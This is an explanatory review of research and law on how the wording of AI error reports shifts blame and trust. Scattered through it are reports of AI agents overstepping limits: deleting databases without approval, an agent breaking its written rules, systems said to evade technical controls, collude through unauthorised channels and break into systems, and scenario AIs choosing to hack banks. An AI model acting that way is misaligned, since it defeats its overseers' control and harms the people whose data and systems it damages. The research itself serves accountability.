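Petersen and Almor's conclusion about the company is more worrying for oversight. In their interpretation, experienced readers do not treat the AI as a responsible agent but still think that the company did less. Experience would then protect readers against only half of the effect, and the other half would benefit the company. On the reading of the signs given above, this could still be true of the more experienced students, but not of the others.

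"More experienced" is relative to this sample. The average self-rating of experience was 20 out of 100 and the most common was 0, so any student above 20 counted as experienced in the article's graphs. Petersen and Almor warn that technology workers may behave quite differently. An engineer who lets an agent run commands on a live database would be far more experienced than these students, and the experiment tells us little about how that engineer would respond.

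### An earlier result in which the developer became more responsible

An experiment on art suggests that an AI can seem more responsible without every human involved seeming less so, contrary to what critics often assume. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500 and promoted it as the work of an algorithm, although a group of artists had selected and printed it using code that others had written. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) had participants read about a similar artwork. Some read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others about an AI artist with human-like qualities. The artwork either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

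Participants who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human who had used the AI. They also gave the user a smaller share of the award or fine and the technologist a larger one. Epstein and colleagues found no sign that the effect on these three parties depended on whether the outcome was good or bad.

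The technologist's share may have risen because a more capable machine makes its inventor look more important. If that also holds for errors by today's assistants, "The assistant deleted the table" would take responsibility from the engineer who approved the command and give some of it to the company that built the model. The Dr. A.I. ratings can't separate developer from deployer, because Health A.I. is both. But the art experiment also shares a weakness with the Dr. A.I. story. Its participants may have been responding to a different account of who did the work, since a person who works with an "AI artist" has plausibly contributed less than one who uses a tool.

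### Background reading about AI

A much larger experiment found little effect. In *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States without a background in computer science and analysed 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test. Each participant read seven to eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The articles given to 718 of them were about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on services such as Netflix.

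The researchers edited these articles into two versions with the same content. The anthropomorphic version described the AI as doing things that people do, and the other described it as a tool or a mechanism. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". As in the Dr. A.I. story, the editing changed both the verbs and the doer, but these researchers took more care to keep the facts the same.

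Before and after reading, participants considered six short scenarios in which somebody used an AI and harm followed. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. In another, a business sends a client a report that an AI helped to draft, nobody notices its serious mistakes, and the client loses a lot of money. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible, with no ties. Hou and colleagues then compared how much the average rankings changed in the two groups.

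They expressed the results as Bayes factors. Each factor here is the probability of the data if the wording has no effect, divided by the probability of the same data if it has some effect. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence of no effect, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between one third and 3 is inconclusive.

| Party ranked | Language model articles | Recommendation system articles | Both combined |
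|---|---|---|---|
| User | 2.64 (inconclusive) | 1.55 (inconclusive) | 6.67 (no effect) |
| Developer or deployer | 4.91 (no effect) | 3.63 (no effect) | 6.36 (no effect) |
| The AI itself | 2.82 (inconclusive) | 4.33 (no effect) | 7.32 (no effect) |

The developer's result is the most consistent, favouring no effect for both kinds of article. The AI's ranking after the language model articles is the closest match to the Dr. A.I. experiment, but it is inconclusive. That ranking moved 0.07 of a place towards "least responsible" after the plain articles and 0.01 after the anthropomorphic ones, a difference in the direction critics would expect. After the recommendation system articles, the difference was about as small but in the opposite direction.

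A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues treated moving a party by a quarter of a place, or one and a half places in total over six scenarios, as a small but meaningful effect. When they halved that expectation, none of the six factors for the separate technologies reached 3. They describe their conclusions as generally consistent across such changes, but that is too generous for the responsibility results. The data are evidence against effects of about a quarter of a place or more, but they can't rule out much smaller ones.

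Rankings may also be too coarse to show small changes. A participant who comes to hold the AI somewhat more responsible, but less than the user and the developer, will still rank it third. To test whether their method could detect any change, Hou and colleagues had another 97 people read alarming articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These participants became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But there was moderate evidence that their rankings of the user and the developer did not change, and the evidence on their ranking of the AI was inconclusive. The test therefore shows that seven pages of text can change some opinions within an hour, but not that they can change the responsibility rankings.

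The researchers also tested whether readers picked up the wording. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading articles about language models. Those who had read anthropomorphic articles did not go on to use more anthropomorphic language than those who had read plain ones (a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of no difference). This is mildly reassuring for incident reports, because it suggests that reading one text about "thinking" models won't by itself change how an engineer describes the next failure.

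### How both results could hold

The two experiments varied the wording at different points. Petersen and Almor's students read that Dr. A.I. "made an error" and immediately judged that error. Hou and colleagues' participants first read general articles, which described no error of the kind they would later judge, and then judged new scenarios that were worded identically for both groups. Some of those scenarios used agentive wording themselves, such as "the chatbot gives incorrect information". An assistant's error report is more like the Dr. A.I. story in this respect, because the engineer reads it just before deciding what went wrong.

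The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Averaged over all the students, the Dr. A.I. ratings hardly differed between the two versions either. Petersen and Almor found an effect on the AI's rating only when they separated students by experience. Hou and colleagues compared whole groups, which would miss such an effect if the wording affected different people in opposite ways. The two studies' participants may also have differed in experience. About 77% of Hou and colleagues' participants reported some or extensive experience with chatbots or language models, so if experience does protect readers from the effect, few of them would have been open to it.

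The Dr. A.I. effect may also not be real. The evidence comes from one story and one university, and the result would no longer be statistically significant after a modest correction. The best test would be to give several hundred people, including some who work with AI agents every day, two versions of an error report that state the same facts but are worded differently.

### Descriptions by others

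The AI does not describe its own error in either experiment. A narrator tells the story of Dr. A.I., and journalists and companies wrote the articles that Hou and colleagues edited. The results therefore apply to statements like "The assistant deleted the table", and only indirectly to "I deleted the table". Petersen and Almor suggest that preventing a chatbot from using "I" and "my" might make it seem much less like an agent, but they did not test this.

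The participants were also bystanders who had lost nothing and could not be held responsible. The engineer who approved the delete command is among those being judged, and might welcome a report that makes the assistant the grammatical subject more than a student reading about strangers would. Or the engineer might know the system too well for the grammar to matter. Experiments in which people read about someone else's AI can't show which is more likely.

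### What happened matters more than how it is worded

Other experiments vary what the AI did instead of the wording, and their effects are much larger. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* described a legal decision to 300 people and varied how much of it the AI made. On a scale from 1 to 7, the responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 2.0 when its involvement was low to 4.8 when it was high, while the human's fell from 5.6 to 3.9.

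Readers are right to respond to such differences, since an AI that chose to hack a bank has contributed more than one that followed instructions. This suggests that the facts included in an error report matter more than the verb. From "The command you approved deleted the table", the shop's owner learns that a person had a chance to stop the deletion. If the report leaves this out, the owner may conclude that the assistant acted alone, whether the sentence begins with "I", "the assistant" or "the table". A difference in facts may also partly explain the result of the Dr. A.I. experiment, because only the instrument version mentioned the company's data.

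This also affects the strength of the policy argument against human-like language. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a Brookings Institution commentary, warns that such language obscures the people and institutions that design and deploy AI. Freire and colleagues share this concern and add that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies of the wording's effects. So far, the controlled studies give weak and mixed support for the claim that the wording changes whom readers hold responsible.

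However, the argument doesn't depend entirely on readers' opinions. Brookings points out that some legislative texts describe tools that "make" consequential decisions. Such wording could leave it unclear which company has to explain a decision, even if it doesn't change whom the public blames. And even if agentive wording leads people to blame the AI more, they have to decide where to place that blame once they learn that the AI can't bear it, as the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) did.

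## Where blame goes when an AI cannot bear it: mock jurors, Air Canada and "rogue" agents

An AI isn't a legal person in American law, so it can't be sued, bear a share of the fault or compensate anyone. If jurors privately blame it, that blame either disappears or shifts to somebody else, and a real verdict doesn't show which. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, from November 2026, had people divide the fault for the same accident twice, first with the AI among the parties they could blame and then without it.

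The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, as online mock jurors. Each judged two of four fictional lawsuits, producing 398 records. The jurors first learned that an action counts as "legally relevant fault" only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. In every case, a victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both Z Inc., the company that had developed and deployed an AI system called GenAIZ, and the person who had used the system.

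In one lawsuit, a fan made fake recordings of an influencer, and a scammer used them to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI-written diet and also fasted on a friend's advice. In the third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.

The fourth lawsuit resembles the example of the lost customer table. A restaurant owner asked GenAIZ to fix his slow website. GenAIZ found that the server was full, assumed that order data more than a week old was irrelevant, and deleted it without asking for approval. Most of the data belonged to the electronics shop of a neighbour, who had set up the shared server and ignored two emails recommending backups.

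### Dividing the fault twice

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. Of the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants blamed the AI more often when it had clearly contributed to the harm. They did so in about 40% of the records for the leaked novel and 37% for the deleted data, compared with 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the diet.

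Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about how independent it was. One gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault because it deleted "important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another gave it 35% but added that GenAIZ could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. All participants read the same account of each case, with GenAIZ as the subject of verbs such as "assumed" and "deleted", so the experiment can't show whether different wording would have changed these answers.

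In the second phase, the researchers told participants that the AI was not a legal person and had them divide the fault again among the other three parties. Three participants had each originally assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor who used the AI, and 15% to the AI. One moved all 15 points to the company. Another gave the author 12%, the company 47% and the editor 41%, roughly preserving the original proportions. The third gave the author 25%, the company 30% and the editor 45%, so the company's share fell once the AI could not be blamed.

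The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame moves to the user or the victim instead of the company. They used two definitions to look for leakage in the 97 records that had blamed the AI. Under the first, the company should take over the AI's entire share, and it took over noticeably less in 71 records (73%). Under the second, the three remaining parties should keep their original proportions, and the company's share was too low in 26 of 95 records (27%). The other two records gave the AI all of the fault, so the second calculation is impossible for them. The participant who preserved the proportions therefore counts towards the 73% but not the 27%.

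The choice between the two depends on how one sees the company's relationship to its AI. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and under some laws manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were careful. Both comparisons support the higher figure, although the researchers don't endorse either. American courts usually keep the proportions when one of several wrongdoers is bankrupt. In one California case, the remaining shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. But a bankrupt wrongdoer is usually independent of the others, whereas Z Inc. built GenAIZ and put it into use.

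The lower figure also misses important leakage among jurors who gave the company no blame in the first phase. For them, keeping the proportions means giving it none in the second, so the AI's whole share can move to the user and the victim without the company's share counting as too low.

Both percentages leave out the many records that gave the AI no fault. Among all 389 records that passed the reading check, leakage occurred in about 18% under the broad definition and 7% under the narrow one. Some of the leakage may also reflect people changing their minds. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so the researchers can't tell how much the answers would have changed anyway.

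### An illustration with 30 points

Leakage can be expensive for the victim. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and each defendant pays only for its own share. A juror assigns 14% of the fault to the victim, 35% to the company, 21% to the user and 30% to the AI.

| Where the AI's 30 points go | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives | Victim receives if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
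| All to the company | 14 | 65 | 21 | $86,000 | $65,000 |
| All to the user | 14 | 35 | 51 | $86,000 | $35,000 |
| All to the victim | 44 | 35 | 21 | $56,000 | $35,000 |
| Shared in proportion | 20 | 50 | 30 | $80,000 | $50,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim gets the same $35,000 whether the juror moves the AI's points to the user or to the victim. The victim would get nothing in any of the four cases under contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who is even 1% at fault.

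The researchers propose "joint and several liability" for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The victim could then collect the full compensation from either defendant, so it would matter less if the user had no money. The proposal wouldn't help in the 23 records where blame shifted only to the victim.

One objection to such a rule is that jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the third phase, the researchers explained the compensation rules to participants and showed them a calculator that turned their percentages into payments. Some participants learned a rule with a threshold, near which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment. Only 10 of their 258 records crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group whose rules had none. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to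 49%, just enough to preserve the right to compensation, and called this "a small adjustment". None of those who crossed a threshold mentioned the money in explaining their decision.

### Blame without belief in a mind

The study found little sign that participants who attributed more of a mind to AI gave GenAIZ more fault, as we would expect if people blamed an AI because they saw it as a person. At the end, participants rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure. The correlation with the fault they had given GenAIZ was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both results are compatible with no relationship.

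This evidence is limited because two thirds of participants rated both pain and pleasure at 0, which left little variation to correlate with anything. But it agrees with the Dr. A.I. experiment, in which students' general tendency to see human traits in things did not predict how responsible they held the AI. Some participants may have blamed GenAIZ simply because it deleted the files. If so, removing "I" from error messages might make an assistant seem less human without reducing how much people blame it.

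### What changes when readers learn about the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) describes experiments about bank hacking in which participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, whereas the mock jurors divided a fixed 100%. Across five studies with people in Britain and the United States, the researchers varied whether the AI or a user named Henry Brown chose the crime. One study also added the AI's developer to the story.

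| What participants read | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a known risk | 88 | 49 | 78 |
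| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack, and the developer had skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The AI carried out the hack in all five versions, but participants blamed it much more when it had chosen the crime itself. It made no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. Participants still blamed people more than machines. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank, his average blame was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision.

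Participants blamed the developer even though it was furthest from the crime. When the AI chose to hack, they blamed the developer more than the AI. Average blame for the user, Brown, fell from 50 to 36 when the story included the developer, even though the new version also described him leaving the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. Average blame for the AI did not change significantly.

However, when the researchers added the developer, they also removed a paragraph about Brown's wish to fund a political campaign. His average blame was 45 in the first study, which had neither the paragraph nor the developer. Part of the fall from 50 to 36 may therefore be due to the missing motive.

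In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 70 for the language model and 79 for the tool. A report that mentions "the model", "the tool" and "the command" separately might therefore make the person who gave the instruction seem less important, even if it includes everything that person did. But this version also lacked the paragraph about the campaign, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

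People are willing to blame a company if they know what it did wrong. In the developer study, participants learned that the company had skipped safety tests or ignored the results. The agent that deleted the customer table could report the command and the engineer's approval, but it would probably have no information about what tests the developer had run or who had decided to give it access to live data, so even a completely accurate report could direct attention to the engineer.

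### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in 2019 for cases in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person takes the impact, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* relates its finding of leakage to this idea.

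SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the term to AI agents at work. It describes a study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, who interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs, an AI made the decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. The researchers call these workers "explainers-of-record". One of them described being the person "sitting in front of the customer" while the system decided. The researchers chose the interviews to show contrasting cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common this is.

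Some advice on managing AI could make the problem worse. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published recommendations based on a survey of 29 experts. They included naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and sharing responsibility among the developers, the company that deploys the system and the people who decide what it is for. SmarterArticles argues that these two recommendations conflict, because it is much easier to put one employee's name on a form than to make several organisations share responsibility.

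An approval prompt creates a similar record. If the engineer had to approve dozens of commands an hour and couldn't easily tell which database each would affect, "The command you approved deleted the table" makes their control look greater than it was. The report would be fairer if it included what the prompt showed them.

The mock jurors shifted blame from the AI to victims as well as to the nearest operator. On the broad definition, blame leaked to the user in 48 of the 97 records and to the victim in 40, with 17 records counted in both groups. Elish's term doesn't cover the victims, most of whom had not been operating anything. The distinction is less clear in the data loss case, where the victim had also managed the server.

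### What the law does with the AI's share

The best-known legal decision on who is responsible for an AI's error is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Employees later said the airline didn't allow this, and Moffatt claimed a refund.

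According to the tribunal, Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Low (2024), in *Re*, an email to a mailing list for legal scholars, picks out this passage of the decision as one of the two most important. The airline didn't explain its argument. The tribunal concluded that the argument "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada is often said to have claimed that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but this was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for it.

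The tribunal also refused to blame the customer. According to Business Law Today, it decided that a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, so it is mainly useful as an example. The case was also easy in one respect, since the chatbot only gave information and the airline controlled the whole website. The engineer's assistant, by contrast, acted on somebody else's system after a person had approved the command.

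California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that it did so autonomously. They can still argue that another person was at fault. In the example with 30 points, Z Inc. couldn't leave the points with the AI but could argue that they belong to the user or the victim, so the law doesn't address leakage.

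Other laws are more specific about who should take the AI's share of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, that divides fault in discrimination cases involving automated decisions between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The European Union's new rules on defective products, which apply to AI products released from 9 December 2026, don't require the victim to prove that the company was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them.

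*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits under existing law instead of new rules. It also reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that act outside their instructions. For example, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking law is poorly suited to agents, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan). The main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, so if an agent breaks into a system that nobody wanted it to enter, there may be no person with the necessary intention.

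Chesterman (2026) draws a similar line in *They can book trips and manage work projects*. He thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when "delegation becomes loss of control". The deletion of the customer table is one of the easier cases, because somebody gave the agent a task, gave it access and approved the command.

### The argument over "rogue" agents

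Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks human-like language helps companies avoid liability. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he is chairman. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that if a tool did what somebody told it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He also claimed that when AI companies had described systems as slipping out of human control, the audit trails showed that the systems had done what they were told.

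The FTC has the power to act on this view. It has opened an investigation that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems. The agency plans to seek testimony from executives, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. But Ferguson's remarks are not law. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, calls them an "enforcement instinct" without a rule, statute or court ruling behind it.

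Like Ferguson, Brinsa is suspicious of the vocabulary. He argues that words such as "decide", "refuse" and "go rogue" make software sound like an employee who ignored company policy. He adds that an agent can work out its own intermediate steps, but people and organisations supply the access that makes those steps dangerous.

Several members of the expert panel described by SmarterArticles made the same criticism. Amit Shah, the chief executive of an AI company, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a governance fiction that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Chesterman warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to launder responsibility, and summed up the result as "the model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged". But another panelist, Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University, strongly disagreed that governance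 must fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers.

None of these critics shows that such language has reduced a company's liability. The legal sources describe only one attempt to separate a chatbot from its owner, Air Canada's, and it failed. The language's effect on public opinion is also uncertain, because the experiments by Petersen and Almor and by Hou and colleagues found weak results for wording. The strongest support for the critics comes from the mock jurors, because some people blame an AI without transferring that blame to the company, but the researchers didn't test whether a word like "rogue" makes this more likely.

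A good reply to the criticism is that a statement about what a model did can be accurate. Brinsa concedes that the agent that deleted the software company PocketOS's production database did break its written rules. Chesterman describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its systems had evaded technical controls during security tests, collaborated through unauthorised channels and broken into systems they were not supposed to reach. Ferguson's claim about audit trails is also hard to reconcile with that disclosure. A company that described this as a tool following instructions would hide the most important fact about the incident.

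The difference matters for preventing the next failure as well as for assigning blame. If an agent followed a bad instruction, the company should correct it. Better instructions may not help if the agent ignored a good one, so the company should then restrict what the agent can do. Engineers need to know which of these happened, and it is difficult to explain that in a report without making the agent the subject of some verbs. Brinsa himself objects to the claim that systems "decide", but a few sentences later he writes that the PocketOS agent "decided on its own" to fix a problem.

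The criticism is more convincing for "rogue" than for ordinary verbs such as "deleted". "The agent deleted the database" leaves open who should have prevented it, while "the agent went rogue" implies that the people in charge had lost control of the agent, and perhaps that they couldn't have kept control. A company that uses the phrase should therefore have to show what limits it had set and how the agent got past them.

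Calling the agent a tool has a disadvantage too. Ferguson's comparison draws attention to whoever instructed the tool, who in the case of the lost table was the engineer, not the developer. In the art experiment by Epstein and colleagues, people assigned more responsibility to the human user when the text described the AI as a tool. Ferguson has not usually been quick to blame developers either. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because he didn't think a company should be liable merely for selling a product that customers could misuse.

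Neither description establishes who was in control. Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need logs for that, recording who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced. An agent that makes an error can report some of this, such as the command it ran and the rule it broke. The shop's owner would have to get the rest from the people who set up the agent.

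## "I" against "the system": experiments on trust in and reliance on chatbot answers

The engineer who lost the customer table also has to decide how closely to check the assistant's next command. The blame experiments offer little guidance on this, because their participants read someone else's description of an AI and never had to use its output. In experiments on chatbot answers, people read the AI's own words and then judge the answer or act on it. These experiments vary the wording of answers, not of error reports, so they give only indirect evidence about how an admission of error would affect trust and reliance.

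### The same answers from "I" and from "the system"

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 adults in the United States put 20 fixed questions to a simulated chatbot. Participants clicked "Ask", watched three dots for a second and a half, and then saw an answer the researchers had written in advance. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. The rest of the answer was the same. Half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud, which made four groups of about 540 people.

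The questions covered medications, health, careers, travel and cooking. One asked for the dose of the drug Levaquin, and another asked where the world's tallest tree is. After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and human-like the system was.

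"I" had no overall effect on any of these five ratings, but people who heard the voice found the system more human-like and its answers more accurate. The pronoun mattered only for particular topics. When the system used "I", participants rated its answers about medications as more accurate and less risky, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The paper's abstract mentions that "I" increased trust in one context but omits that it reduced trust in another.

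Both effects were tiny. In a regression for ordered categories, the coefficient for "I" on the rated accuracy of medication answers was 0.05. If the researchers coded the two wordings as +1 and −1, as is usual, switching from "the system" to "I" multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.11. A 50% chance of rating a medication answer at least "mostly accurate" would then rise to between 52% and 53%. For careers, "I" multiplied the odds by about 0.92. Adding the voice multiplied them by about 1.22 across all topics.

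The accuracy results are also less certain than they look. The reported margin of error for the effect of the voice is 0.004 for accuracy, but 0.03 for risk and 0.04 for checking, even though the same people gave all three ratings. Participants differed so much in how generously they rated accuracy that a sample of this size should produce a margin of at least 0.03. The margins for medications and careers also look too small, since the margin for health in the same analysis is about 0.016. If their true margins are closer to that, the medication effect is about three times its margin of error instead of eleven, and the career effect is a little over twice its margin instead of eight times. The medication result would still be significant, but no longer overwhelming.

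Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" made the system seem like an expert on medications, because its answers on that topic contained detailed information, but made its career advice seem more subjective. They call the first explanation speculative. The two explanations are compatible, but together they could account for almost any result, because a reader can take "I" as a sign of either expertise or mere opinion.

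Even if the medication effect is real, it isn't evidence of overreliance, because all of the answers were accurate as far as the researchers knew, so participants who rated them higher were judging better. The risk ratings are also hard to interpret, because participants rated how bad an error would be, not how likely it was. The closest measure of vigilance was whether participants would check the answer elsewhere. "I" made no overall difference to this rating, and its only effect was that participants were slightly more likely to say they would check travel answers when the system used both "I" and a voice.

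The researchers note that participants may also have stopped reading an opening phrase that they saw 20 times in a row. An engineer doesn't see "I deleted the table" 20 times in a row, so they might notice the pronoun in an error report more.

### A second look at the same data

In 2026 the research team reanalysed data from the 2024 experiment to look for differences between generations, so the new analysis is not a replication. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,485 of the original participants, in four groups aged 18–26, 27–42, 43–57 and 58–77. A summary on Google's research site, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives the number as 1,530.

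The new study by Cohn and colleagues is still a useful check on the medication result, which it didn't reproduce. They report no effect of "I" on any rating. Their analysis of accuracy, like the 2024 one, let the effect of the pronoun vary by topic. The 2024 analysis allowed only for some people giving higher ratings in general, while the new one also allowed for some people being more sceptical about particular topics and some questions attracting higher ratings. The smaller sample could still have hidden a very small effect. The new analyses of risk and checking did not let the effect vary by topic, so they didn't retest the finding that "I" makes medication answers seem less risky.

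Age mattered more than the pronoun. The youngest group found the system less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than average. The oldest group found it more human-like than average but still rated its answers as less accurate, which fits poorly with the common assumption that people believe a chatbot more when it seems more human. Across the whole 2024 sample, people who found the system more human-like tended to find it more trustworthy, but using "I" didn't make it seem more human-like.

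Whether participants said they would check an answer depended mostly on the stakes. They were more likely to say they would check answers about health and medications than answers about cooking or travel, and this difference was larger among older people. They were also more likely to check if they thought an error would be risky, and less likely if they thought the answer was accurate. If the engineer behaves similarly, they will scrutinize a command that affects live data more than one that affects a test copy, whichever pronoun the assistant uses.

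### Doubt in the first person

Ratings don't measure whether people act on an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* by asking 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. The questions were too difficult for most people to answer from memory, and participants could use any source they liked, except that 114 of them worked without AI. The other 290 also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers had adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023.

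The three groups with AI differed only in the hedges, or expressions of doubt, in the answers they saw. One group of 104 saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers. These were in the first person for 92 participants, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and impersonal for 94, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four, and the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

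| | No AI | AI, no hedge | AI, first-person hedge | AI, impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Final answer wrong when the AI was wrong | 35% | 67% | About 52% | About 60% |
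| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical models. The row for wrong AI answers measures overreliance, because the questions were yes-or-no and anyone who got one wrong gave the same answer as the AI. The two approximate figures in that row are simple averages of the results for hedged and unhedged answers. People without the AI also got 35% of these questions wrong, so only the part above 35% can be due to the AI.

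Compared with no hedge, the first-person hedge significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and confidence in its answers, and significantly increased their accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same directions, none of them significant. Based on an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to lower overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the first-person hedge still gave the wrong answer about half of the time.

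People without AI were the most accurate, and they spent less time on each question than people who saw unhedged answers (1.6 minutes compared with 2.1). This is mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. A more reliable system would compare better. It would also have less reason to hedge, and users might then pay more attention to the remaining hedges.

Participants became less sure of the AI's answers but not of their own final answers. One explanation is that they replaced some of their trust in the AI with trust in other sources. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. But the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in how often they clicked on the sources linked in the answers, and these clicks are the experiment's only direct record of checking. Participants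 said they based 64% to 72% of their final answers partly on reading those sources, but they clicked on a link in only 31% to 35% of cases. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links.

### Comparing the two hedges directly

Compared with no hedge, the first-person hedge had significant effects and the impersonal one did not. This doesn't show that the two hedges differ in their effects, which would require comparing them directly.

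The figures for agreement show why. Suppose the standard error of the difference between any two groups is 3 percentage points, so that a difference has to be about 6 points to be significant. The first-person hedge reduced agreement by 6.1 points, which is just enough, and the impersonal hedge reduced it by 3.3 points, which is too little. But the two hedged groups differed by only 2.8 points, which is also too little. One hedge can therefore have a significant effect and the other not, even though the difference between the two hedges isn't significant.

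Kim and colleagues compared the hedges directly and found no significant difference in agreement, confidence, accuracy, time or the use of sources. The only significant difference was that people wanted to use the system less after the first-person hedge (2.91 compared with 3.36). They nevertheless write in their discussion that "perspective matters" because the first-person hedge had stronger effects. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment supports it only for people's desire to use the system, not for their reliance on it. The experiment also doesn't show that the hedges are equally effective, because a comparison between groups of about 90 people can easily miss a small difference.

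Comparing answers within each group would even favour the impersonal hedge, if significance alone decided the matter.

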